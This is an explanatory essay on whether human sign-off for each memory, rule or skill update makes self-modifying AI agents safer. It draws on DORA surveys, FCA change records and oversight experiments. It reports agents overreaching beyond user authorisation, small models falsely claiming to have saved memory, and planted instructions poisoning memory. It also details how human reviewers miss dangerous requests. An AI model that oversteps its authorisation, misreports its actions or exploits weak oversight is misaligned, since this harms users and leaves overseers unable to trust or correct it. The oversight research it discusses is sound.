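# Does Human Approval of Every Change Make Self-Modifying AI Agents Safer?

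## What does a person approve when an agent changes itself?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. The model reads a request, calls tools such as a command line or a web browser, reads the results and continues until the task is done. Some agents also keep notes for later use. A self-modifying agent makes lasting changes to its own memory, rules, skills or code that shape its later behaviour. An update is a single proposed lasting change to memory, rules or skills.

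Updates can make an agent better at its work, but a wrong update stays in force until somebody removes it. One common safeguard is per-change sign-off, which requires a person to approve each update before it takes effect. Whether this reduces harm depends partly on what the person sees when deciding and partly on what the agent later does with the update's text.

### How an agent changes without retraining

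Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. Most self-modifying agents in use don't change the weights. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers have moved abilities out of the weights and into the software around the model. In its example, an agent must add a feature to a large codebase, run the tests and submit the result. The agent gets the background from stored project memory, and the conventions and order of work from written procedures. The model may be unchanged, but it now works from different text.

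The agent writes this text after it finishes a task or gets stuck on part of one. It condenses the lesson into a few lines and saves them to memory, to a rule file (a text file of standing instructions that it reads at the start of its work) or to a skill (a stored procedure that it can reuse on later tasks). In a later session, the software adds those lines to the model's input, and the model acts on them.

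Hermes Agent, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, keeps all three. Its documentation page *Persistent Memory* describes two small memory files, one with up to 2,200 characters of notes about the working environment (typically 8 to 15 entries) and one with up to 1,375 characters about the user. The software copies both into the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before any request. Rule files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md also go into every conversation, according to the documentation index, *Hermes Agent*. Skills can be much longer, so the model first receives only their names and descriptions and loads the full text when a task calls for it. *Skills System*, another documentation page, describes the agent writing a skill after working out a multi-step procedure, finding a way past an error, or being corrected by the user.

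One sample memory entry in that documentation records that a staging server "needs SSH port 2222, not 22". A staging server is a private copy of a live system used for testing, and SSH is the usual protocol for logging in to a remote machine, with 22 as its standard port. Suppose an agent is installing a new version of a website there. It tries port 22, fails, finds the right number in a configuration file and completes the job. It then calls its memory tool with the operation "add" and the one-line entry. The owner has turned approval on, so the entry waits in a queue until the owner reads and approves it. The software then appends it to the memory file.

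The new line does not affect the current session, because the software copied the memory when that session began. The next session starts with the line in its prompt. When the owner asks the agent to restart a service on the same server, it connects on port 2222 at the first attempt, and it will do so in every later session as long as the line remains. The line has this effect only if it is actually written to the file, and Nous Research warns that small models often say they have saved something without calling the memory tool.

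Saved mistakes persist too. If an administrator moves the server back to port 22, the entry will send every new session to the wrong port. If the agent had written that all the company's servers need port 2222, the error would also have affected its work on machines it had never tried. An update is harmful if it makes later work worse than it would have been without the update. The cause may be an error, the loss of a useful note, or hostile instructions that somebody planted in a document the agent read.

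### Inside the approval gate

An approval gate comes after an agent proposes the text of a change and before that change is saved. Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* describes one in the company's coding assistant. The agent drafts a memory during a conversation, and the summary of that turn then shows "1 Pending Memory". The user clicks on it to open a review screen.

The next step is to compare the change with the current state, usually in a diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes. Hermes Agent's memory tool once had a "replace" operation that overwrote a whole entry. Models used it to change a single phrase and so erased the other facts in the entry. A reviewer who saw only the new text in such a case would have found nothing wrong, because it didn't show which facts had been removed. Nous Research has since withdrawn the operation. For skills, it offers a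 full diff on the command line, but messaging apps show a shortened one, and the list of pending skill changes gives a one-line summary of each.

The person can then, at minimum, approve or reject the change. Augment Code also lets the user edit the draft before saving it. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common message format for agent memory in which a reviewer can also merge the new record with an existing one, or delete an older record that the new one replaces. Its review requests include the operation, the agent's identity, the original request, a diff against the current state and, optionally, the reasoning behind the change.

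The software writes a change only after a person approves it, and until then the agent must not be able to access the text. Memorywire marks pending records so that searches don't return them. For changes and deletions, Hermes Agent also ties the approval to the exact entry the person saw, and it rejects the write if that entry has since changed. Without this check, an approved edit could be applied to text the person had never read.

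Finally, the software keeps a log of decisions. In memorywire's format, a reply includes whether the reviewer approved, who the reviewer was, when they decided and, optionally, why. The log can show who approved an update, but it cannot show that they read it. Rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to a rejection, leaves the same log entry as an approval after careful review.

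Munirathinam says that no existing memory framework offers this kind of human review, but Hermes Agent does, according to its developer's current documentation. The paper's evaluation covers retrieval, an attack by a rogue memory store, compatibility between storage systems and recovery from poisoned memory. None of these tests involves a person reviewing updates, so the paper provides no evidence of how many bad updates reviewers stop.

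### How much one approval covers

Strict per-change sign-off requires a separate decision for each update. Hermes Agent works this way when the owner turns the gate on, but its approve command also accepts "all", which approves the queued updates together as a batch. Memorywire has an optional shortcut: after a set number of consistent decisions on a pattern, the software automatically allows further updates of that pattern and logs each one. Its default gate also doesn't cover "expire", the operation that removes or demotes old records under a standing policy, so a note can disappear without anyone approving its removal.

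In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a person can approve a much larger unit of change. The agents keep their memory in a collection of text documents. A process called dreaming reviews past work and reorganises that collection. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can let dreaming update memory automatically or have people review the changes first. The same announcement reports that the legal software company Harvey saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests of agents with dreaming.

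Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process, called a dream, that takes an existing memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. The dream merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries, adds new insights and saves the result in a separate store, leaving the original unchanged. A developer can inspect the new store, then attach it to future sessions or discard it. Anthropic's instructions mention a review at this point, but the sample code uses the new store in a new session without one. A reviewer can correct individual entries in the new store, but attaching it means approving all the mergers, deletions and additions together, and a large store can have many of them.

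None of these products requires approval for every update. Hermes Agent's approval gates for memory and skills are both off by default, though the automatic review that runs after a conversation must still queue its edits and deletions of memory entries for approval. It can add new entries freely. In memorywire, the field that makes approval mandatory for a new memory is false by default. By contrast, *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud framework in which a subject expert must approve every correction rule, after software has checked the rule's format and its effect on other cases. Changes to the core rule book need approval from several stakeholders. Because the correction rules repair the agent's output after the fact and do not enter its prompt, this design is similar to memory approval but not the same.

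### Approving an update is not approving an action

Many agents also stop before a risky step, such as deleting files, and wait for permission. Hermes Agent uses the same approve-or-deny procedure for skill updates as for dangerous commands. The two requests look alike on the screen, but a command is a single action, while a skill update can change how the agent handles later tasks.

When a person approves a login to the staging server, they approve one event. They know the command, the machine and the purpose, and they usually see the result within seconds. Approving the note about port 2222 affects every later session that reads it, including sessions for work nobody has thought of yet. An approved change can also affect other agents. Claude Managed Agents sessions start fresh, but Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes how several sessions can share a store, so that what one writes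 is passed to the others. Hermes Agent can edit skills in a folder that other AI tools also use, so one approved edit may change the instructions for all of them.

Wrongly approving an update is in one respect safer than wrongly approving a command. A line of memory does nothing until an agent reads it, so an owner who notices a bad entry early can delete it before it does any harm, whereas a deleted database may be impossible to recover. The two kinds of approval can also work together. If a faulty skill contains a command that erases files, requiring approval for dangerous commands gives a person another chance to stop it each time the agent tries to run it.

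Most direct research on human approval concerns commands or software releases. Findings about how attentively people review commands may also apply to memory updates, because in both cases a person reads a short request and presses a button. Findings about how well people foresee a command's consequences apply less well, because the consequences of a memory update come later and depend on tasks that do not yet exist.

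### What "safer" means

A safeguard makes an agent safer, in the sense used here, if it lowers the expected harm per day:

H = n × p × (1 − d) × E × L

Here n is the number of updates the agent proposes in a day, and p is the share of them that are harmful. The catch rate, d, is the share of harmful updates that a check stops. Exposure, E, is the share of work that a harmful update affects, multiplied by the time until somebody removes it. L is the loss per unit of exposure. The product of the first three factors is the number of harmful updates that take effect per day, and the product of the last two is the average loss from each.

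An entry that spoils a quarter of the agent's work for eight working days has an exposure of two days, the same as an entry that spoils all of the work for two days. L is the loss from one full day of spoiled work, measured in money or whatever else the owner cares about.

| Safeguard | What it does | Factor it lowers or raises |
|---|---|---|
| Per-change sign-off | A person can reject an update before it takes effect | Raises d |
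| Admission test | An update must pass an automated trial before the agent may keep it | Raises d |
| Staged rollout | A small share of agents or tasks gets the change first, and more follow only if measurements stay good | Lowers E, through the share of work affected |
| Rollback | An operator restores an earlier version of the memory, rules or skills | Lowers E, through time |
| Stricter guidance on what to save | The agent drafts fewer and better updates | Lowers n and p |
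| Read-only memory | Some sessions can read a store but not write to it | Lowers n |
| Approval of risky actions | A person can stop a damaging command that a bad update has prompted | Lowers L |

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the harm. A reviewer who stops half of all harmful updates reduces harm as much as a rollback procedure that removes them in half the time. When two checks act on the same factor, their combined effect depends on whether they miss the same updates. A reviewer and an admission test that each catch half of the harmful updates will together catch three quarters if their misses are unrelated, but only half if they miss the same ones.

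The formula's simplifications could make a safeguard look better than it is. E and L are averages over the updates that get through, and a check can change those averages. Reviewers may mostly catch blunders that somebody would have noticed within a day anyway, and miss subtle errors that last for months. A catch rate of one half would then remove less than half of the harm. The formula also treats each update separately, so it omits damage from updates that are harmless alone but harmful together. Finally, it leaves out the benefits of updates, so it doesn't count what is lost when a reviewer achieves a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything and the agent never improves.

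In an invented example, a company's agent proposes 40 updates a day, and 1 in 200 is harmful. These figures do not estimate any real agent's error rate. They give n × p = 0.2 harmful updates a day, or an average of one every five working days. With no check, all of them take effect. If checks catch half of the harmful updates, one takes effect every ten working days on average, and if they catch nine tenths, one takes effect every fifty. To reach either rate by sign-off alone, somebody has to read 200 proposals a week, of which an average of 199 are harmless.

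## What has software engineering found about approving changes before release?

Many software companies have required approval for changes to live systems for decades, though most of those changes are harmless. Some companies send changes to a change advisory board, a group outside the development team that approves them before release. Others rely on peer review by a colleague who works on the same system, and some have no approval step. Researchers can compare how releases turn out under each approach.

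### How DORA measured releases

Most of the evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that now belongs to Google. DevOps combines building software with running it, and favours small, frequent releases. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports on four years of surveys, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. The researchers recruited through mailing lists and social media, targeting mainly people who already knew DevOps, and asked them to invite friends and colleagues.

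Respondents described the main application or service they worked on. Four of their answers made up the measure of performance:

- lead time, which runs from the moment a developer commits code until that code works in the live system
- deployment frequency, or how often the organisation releases code
- time to restore service after an outage or similar incident
- change fail rate, the share of changes that degrade the service or need a repair, such as a patch or a return to the earlier version

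Lead time and deployment frequency measure speed, while restore time and change fail rate measure stability. A clustering algorithm grouped survey respondents with similar answers, without any information about which answers were good. The fastest group was also the most stable. In 2017 the high performers released code 46 times as often as the low performers, their changes were a fifth as likely to fail, and they recovered from downtime 170 times faster.

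The high performers made 46 times as many releases with a fifth of the failure rate, so they had about nine times as many failed releases. But if each failure lasted 1/170 as long, their service was broken for only about a twentieth as much time. These figures are rough because they multiply comparisons between groups. They still suggest that, in the formula for expected harm, the high performers' greatest advantage was in exposure, E, rather than in the number of failures.

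### Four ways of approving a change

Forsgren and colleagues also asked how teams got their changes approved, and compared four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Software delivery performance |
|---|---|
| A manager or board outside the team approves all changes | Lower |
| Only high-risk changes, such as database changes, need approval | No correlation |
| Colleagues review one another's changes | Higher |
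| No approval process | Higher |

Forsgren and colleagues found that outside approval was associated with longer lead times, less frequent releases and slower recovery, and had "no correlation with change fail rate". They concluded that it was "worse than having no change approval process at all". Yates quotes the passage in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, an article published by a seller of deployment software.

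The surveys showed no sign that an approval step lowers the change fail rate. It should lower that rate if it raises the catch rate, d, as intended, because fewer bad changes would reach the live system. The surveys also showed slower recovery with approval, which raises exposure. One likely reason is that a repair is itself a change, so a rule that covers all changes also delays repairs. The same can happen with an agent. Hermes Agent's automatic review must queue its deletions, so a wrong note it has already found can keep misleading the agent until the owner looks at the queue.

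Peer review did well in the same surveys, and it is a form of per-change approval, since a person reads each change and can refuse it. Forsgren and colleagues recommended it based on their results. Split (2020), another software vendor, quotes their recommendation, which pairs review within the team with an automated pipeline that detects and rejects bad changes. The results therefore count against approval by people far from the work who put every change through one procedure, but not against human approval in general.

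The book is inconsistent about boards. Its first chapter lists having a board among the factors that did not predict performance, but its second says that boards correlate negatively with both speed and stability. The second statement fits the detailed result if "stability" means recovery time. The first is harder to reconcile with that result, though having a board may make little difference if it sees only a few of a company's changes.

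### Heavyweight and clear processes

A year after the book appeared, DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) returned to approval, surveying almost 1,000 people and treating heavyweight processes and clear processes separately. A process was heavyweight if significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a board, or from a senior manager. It was clear if team members knew the steps from "submitted" to "accepted" and were confident of getting through them in good time.

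Respondents with a heavyweight approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers, the top group. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower change fail rate. Additional approvals were associated with slower delivery, larger and less frequent releases, and higher failure rates.

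The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence about safety than it seems, because two of the four measures concern speed. One of these, lead time, includes any days that a finished change spends waiting for a board, so a company whose board meets once a week would score badly even if every release were flawless. Yates gives the example of a change that takes an hour to write and then waits up to 168 hours for the weekly meeting. The low performers were also only 12% of the sample, or roughly 120 people.

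The direct test of failure rates is more relevant, but the 2019 report describes earlier research on it inconsistently. One paragraph says earlier research found that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means fewer failures. The next says that finding no link between approval and lower failure rates is consistent with earlier research. Both paragraphs cite the same 2014 report. The safest reading is that DORA has not shown that outside approval reduces failures. Its evidence that extra approvals increase failures is weaker, because it depends on a series of associations between approvals and delay, delay and larger batches, and larger batches and failure.

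### Do failures lead to approvals?

Approval boards could be correlated with poor performance because companies that perform poorly set them up. Yates writes that companies sometimes introduce boards after a run of failed releases. DORA's current guidance lists this as a common mistake and warns that it makes things worse by delaying changes and leading to larger batches of changes. Even if that warning is wrong, the practice distorts comparisons between companies with and without boards.

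Suppose that 30% of releases fail at one group of companies and 15% at another. The first group sets up approval boards, which halve its failure rate to 15%. A survey taken afterward would show no correlation between having a board and the failure rate, even though the boards had prevented half of the first group's failures.

Forsgren and colleagues explain that causal analysis generally requires randomised studies and that they lacked the data for it. Instead, they tested theory-based predictions on surveys that each covered a single point in time. Testing predictions guards against some accidental correlations, but these surveys can't establish whether the approval board or the failures came first. Forsgren and colleagues still tell readers that they may read the arrows in the book's diagrams as "drives" or "impacts", which is a stronger claim than the design supports.

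Other differences between companies could also explain the pattern. In the 2019 survey, organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse than smaller ones. DORA attributed this partly to heavyweight processes and to systems so tightly connected that one team can't change its part alone. Elite teams also had more automation. Among elite performers, 87% used automated unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and 57% used tools that monitor the live system. Among low performers, the figures were 57% and 13%. If a team has peer review, good tests and good monitoring, the review may contribute little to its stability.

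The survey answers were also imprecise. Respondents chose a range for their failure rate instead of looking it up in a log, and the lowest range was 0–15%. A company that cut its rate from 12% to 3% would have given the same answer before and after. In the foreword to *Accelerate*, Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software development, cautions that surveys capture subjective perceptions and that the sample may not reflect the wider industry. He wanted other teams to confirm the results by other methods.

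Toby Weston, an engineer at Deutsche Bank, ran the DORA survey inside the bank and describes it in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. He worried that experienced teams might judge themselves more harshly while less mature teams might overrate themselves, which would make the real gap between good and bad teams wider than the reported one. But a sample of DevOps enthusiasts could bias the results the other way, because the DevOps movement has long regarded approval boards as an obstacle.

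The surveys can't rule out that boards prevent some failures, but a large benefit is less plausible. For the surveys to miss one, the tendency of unstable companies to set up boards would have to offset it almost exactly, or the whole improvement would have to fall within one of the survey's wide ranges. The second is a real possibility for agents. In the invented example of 40 updates a day, 1 in 200 was harmful, and DORA's scale puts that rate in the same range as one twenty times as high.

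### What a regulator found in the records

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, came closer to what Fowler had asked for. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) draws on questionnaires, workshops, and records of more than a million changes that a sample of firms made to their live systems in 2019. King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* reports that the average firm made 35,000 changes that year, so the sample must have included roughly two to three dozen firms.

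Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* reports that only 1.6% of the changes led to an incident. For major changes, which carry a high risk or have a large impact, the rate was 3.8%. These rates would fall in DORA's lowest range. However, the failures could be serious. Changes caused 7.4% of all incidents that affected customers, but 24% of those that firms classed as high severity.

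Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that at some firms the board had not rejected any. The FCA questioned whether such boards were an effective check. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that the FCA also suggested they might act more as "flight control", which would mean coordinating changes rather than judging them.

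A high approval rate does not by itself prove rubber-stamping. If a board approves 900 of 1,000 major changes and 3.8% of those approved cause incidents, that makes about 34 incidents. The 100 rejected changes never ran, so nobody knows how many would have failed. The board's catch rate could be anywhere from zero, if none would have failed, to about 75% (100 of 134 bad changes), if all would have, and its approval rate would still be 90%. Where bad changes are rare, a good reviewer must approve nearly everything. In the invented example, a perfect reviewer would approve 199 updates out of 200.

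The FCA counted about 2,600 incidents from major changes, or around 100 for an average firm in the sample. If a board at such a firm rejected nothing in a year, none of its votes prevented an incident. The board may still have helped before the vote, for example if developers prepared more carefully because they expected questions, or withdrew a weak proposal. The FCA's figures don't show how often that happened.

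Most firms that answered the FCA's questions were confident that they could assess risks and approve major changes well. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) points out that the wider findings did not support this confidence, and that respondents had probably overrated their own work. An agent's owner who reports reading every update carefully may also be overrating their own review.

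The FCA also found fewer failures at firms that released smaller changes more often, had less old technology, spent a larger share of their technology budget on change, and managed risk continuously rather than periodically. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. The FCA listed strong governance and robust testing among the features of successful change, and heavy reliance on manual review among the practices that contributed to failure.

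These findings have the same weakness as DORA's, because firms that follow one good practice tend to follow others, which makes the effects hard to separate. Among firms that released changes at least weekly, 78% had a mostly or fully automated deployment process. The FCA found that no single measure made success more likely, but it studied so few firms that it could hardly have separated the effects. It also didn't compare firms that had boards with firms that didn't. It does add actual failure rates to the survey findings, and evidence that a formal approval step can run for a year without rejecting a single change.

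Emergency changes, which firms make under time pressure, led to incidents in 1.5% of cases, slightly less often than changes in general. This counts against the idea that more deliberation means fewer failures. The FCA could not say why the rate was lower. Staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or an incident may already have been open, so a failed repair might not have been counted as a new one.

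### What a colleague can catch

A colleague can review a change better than a board because the colleague knows how the system behaves. Suppose a developer shortens the time that a shop's website waits for the payment service from 30 seconds to 3. The diff is a single line and looks like an improvement. A colleague who knows that payments often take five seconds will object at once, while a board member from another department has no reason to.

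Yates describes board meetings where people from across the organisation review a week's changes by asking the same one or two questions about each, such as whether it will cause downtime and whether there is a plan to undo it. These questions are sensible, but in the payment example a developer could answer both truthfully, satisfy the board and still break the shop. DORA similarly says in its guidance that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications.

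A reviewer's knowledge of the system matters more than membership of the team. Yates advises a web developer who has to change a database procedure to ask a database administrator to review it. Yates also says that the more code reviewers have to read, the less carefully they read it and the fewer suggestions they make. These are a consultant's observations, and Yates gives no figures for the share of defects reviewers catch.

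Even a well-informed colleague misses things. In the payment example, another team's program might depend on the old waiting time, and the diff would not show it. The FCA noted that manual testing and peer review are still prone to human error. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, assumes that some subtle bugs will get past both reviewers and automated tests, and discusses how to limit the damage once they are live, which is also the purpose of staged release.

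DORA's surveys show that teams with peer review did well overall, but these teams may have had other advantages, and the surveys don't measure how many bad changes reviewers stop. Software engineering research therefore doesn't provide a value of d for peer review that can be put directly into the formula, though it does give reasons to expect a higher value when the reviewer knows the system and the change is small.

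Approval is also meant to prevent fraud, which none of DORA's four measures covers. Financial and security rules often require segregation of duties, which means that someone other than the author must approve a change, so that no one person controls the whole process. A dishonest change that diverts money might never cause an outage, so preventing it would not lower the change fail rate. A board that does nothing to prevent accidents could therefore still be worth having to prevent fraud, though Yates thinks that review by an informed colleague is better for that too. DORA agrees that no individual should control the whole process, and holds that peer review can meet this requirement as long as the system records who approved what.

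### When AI writes the changes

*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. It has no chapter on change approval, so the 2019 results remain DORA's main test of it. Developers' use of AI rose from 76% in 2024 to 90% in 2025 (TechTarget, 2025), and over the same period the relationship between AI use and delivery speed turned from negative to positive. The relationship with stability did not improve, and RedMonk (2025) quotes the finding that AI adoption is "currently associated with increasing instability".

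The researchers estimated that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who used AI more would report being more effective but also report more unstable releases. This is again a survey result, and it doesn't show whether colleagues had reviewed the unstable code. Reviewers may have missed the faults, or teams may have skipped the review to go faster. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, favours something like the second explanation, telling TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and that stability comes second.

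The result suggests that the volume of changes is itself a risk with self-modifying agents. If AI lets a team write changes faster but the later steps stay the same, more faults can get through even when each change is no worse than before. An agent that updates its own memory can increase the volume further, because no developer has to start each change.

### From software releases to agent updates

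The lesson about distance applies best to agents, because it depends on what the reviewer knows, not on what is being changed. The engineer whose agent learned to use port 2222 on a staging server knows the server and saw the first login fail. When asked to approve the agent's note, this engineer is in much the same position as a colleague reviewing code. Augment Code's Memory Review similarly shows a draft memory to the user whose conversation produced it. An administrator who approves notes from fifty agents on Friday afternoon is much more like a change advisory board, as is a developer who has to accept or discard a whole store of memories that Anthropic's dreaming process has reorganised.

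DORA also warns that when all changes go through the same process, people can't give enough time to those that need real concentration. Strict per-change sign-off creates this problem for agents by putting a note about a port number in the same queue as a rule about when the agent may delete files. The four-way comparison gives only weak support for requiring approval of high-risk changes alone. Teams that did this performed neither better nor worse than average, so software engineering research doesn't prove that a selective rule is safer.

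The findings about delay apply only partly to an agent's memory. When a software change waits for a board's approval, customers wait too, and the change gets bundled with others. An agent can usually keep working while a new memory entry awaits approval, though it may repeat a mistake in the meantime. Lead time and deployment frequency, which account for much of the case against boards, therefore matter less for memory. Delayed repairs matter as much as they do in software. An owner who wants to approve new entries could let the agent suspend any entry it has found to be wrong, with the owner approving permanent deletion later.

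Updates are also harder to review than code. A line of code has a fixed meaning, and a programmer can often work out what it will do, but a line of memory is ordinary text that a language model reads along with the rest of its input. The model may follow it, ignore it or apply it where it doesn't belong, and may behave differently on two attempts at the same task. The engineer who knows the staging server can confirm that the port number is right, but that knowledge doesn't help much in predicting what the agent will do with the note on another server.

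Software teams also seldom rely on review alone. *Accelerate* recommends combining peer review with an automated pipeline, and most of the best teams in the 2019 survey also had automated tests. Many memory updates have no test, so a person who approves them only by reading them is following half of the recommendation. The surveys can't show how much of the benefit came from review.

Failures are also harder to count for agents. If a release breaks a website, customers complain and alarms go off, so the company can record a failed change. But there may be no incident to record when a bad memory entry makes an agent slightly worse at its work. The owner would then see a change fail rate close to zero, with or without sign-off. Repeating DORA's comparison for agents would require a way to trace poor work back to the update that caused it.

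When a colleague rejects a developer's change, the developer hears why and can avoid the mistake next time. An agent, however, starts its next session with the same weights and memory. Unless the software saves the rejection and the reason for it where the agent will read them, the agent may propose the same bad update again, and the reviewer will have to catch it again.

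## Do people examine what they approve?

Requiring approval for each change can stop a harmful update only if the reviewer examines it closely enough to see that it should be refused. DORA's surveys and the FCA's records can't show how often reviewers catch harmful changes, because nobody knows how many of the proposed changes were harmful. In experiments, researchers plant the harmful requests themselves and can count how many are refused, though these requests are usually commands rather than memory updates.

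### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic tested how people answer these requests and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

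The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also tried the commands on a classifier, a second AI model that reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its block rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. The other cells of the table can be calculated from those figures.

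| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A person who checked only what the classifier had let through would therefore have stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, or about 5%, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people and the classifier had missed commands independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognize as dangerous. The 5% is a rough estimate because the testers were not working behind a classifier. Reviewers who were might read more carefully because they see fewer requests, or less carefully because they know the classifier has already passed them.

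Anthropic sells the classifier as part of Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default for many customers. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives a false alarm rate for an earlier version, which blocked 0.4% of harmless actions by the company's own staff. That version missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic called switching to the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully.

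The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose and, like members of an outside change advisory board, knew little about the system. An owner would probably do better, though the experiment can't show by how much. Some of the fall to 5% may also have occurred because testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, leaving a larger share of careless people in the late group.

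Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that an AI model graded as seriously harmful, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

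### Two experiments with higher catch rates

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

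One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The first group blocked 59.6% of the overreach, the second 53.9% and the third about 40%. After adjustment, per-action approval blocked 20.1 percentage points more than user-written rules (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

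The rules did badly mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in that group.

Per-action approval was no worse than automated review in Yan's study, and perhaps slightly better. But the AI model referred all seven overreach actions to the participant, so people made the final decision in both groups. The result therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that a classifier catches more than people do. The two human catch rates, 60% and 14%, do conflict.

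*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) also found fairly high catch rates. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt with a short description approved 55% of the malicious requests. Those who also saw the user's original restriction, the full history and a statement of the combined effect approved 24%.

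| Experiment | Harmful requests | Other work during the session | Share stopped by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session | Coding | 14% |
| Yan, every action | 7 of 18 | None | 60% |
| Yan, after a model's review | 7 of 10 | None | 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | None | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 6 of 12 | None | 76% |

Yan's short sessions explain little of the gap. Participants averaged 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, so they had little time to tire, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in their sessions.

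The high share of bad requests is a more plausible explanation, since someone who has just refused one strange request will be watching for the next. But it probably isn't the whole explanation. In Yan's study, seven of the ten requests that reached each participant in the automated-review group were overreach. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of 8, but blocked no more of the overreach. Going from one bad request in a long session to 7 in 18 could still matter more than going from 7 in 18 to 7 in 10. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers who rarely meet a violation may behave differently from their volunteers.

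Whether participants had other work to do may matter as much. Yan's participants and Hossain's volunteers only had to decide, while each request interrupted Anthropic's testers as they tried to write software. Yan's participants had also just answered eight questions about what an assistant should do without asking, which may have made them more wary. The requests they saw described spending, messages and deletions in plain language, so judging them took no technical knowledge.

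Some approvals in Yan's study were not mistakes. In the per-action group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would welcome it. Without that action, the group's catch rate rises to 68%.

Memory review can resemble either setting. A draft memory that appears during a conversation interrupts other work, as a permission request does. An owner who sits down to clear a queue of drafts can give it full attention, but most entries will be harmless. None of these experiments tested people who gave their full attention to requests that were rarely bad.

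### Why people approve without looking

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. A person who has approved 40 harmless requests has learned to expect the next one to be harmless too. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that permissions had been a worry at first, but that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this pattern. Habituation can't explain why testers approved 83% of dangerous commands early on, unless they had formed the habit before the experiment.

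Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) counts a related effect, anchoring, among the biases that impede oversight. Anchoring means that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. An approval gate always presents the agent's decision first. A memory update, for example, arrives as a finished sentence, and the reviewer has to think of a reason to object.

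Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 programmers accept or correct a coding agent's work. Each programmer had six tasks, including two in which the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the supplied checks and two in which the checks failed and exposed the fault. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they missed.

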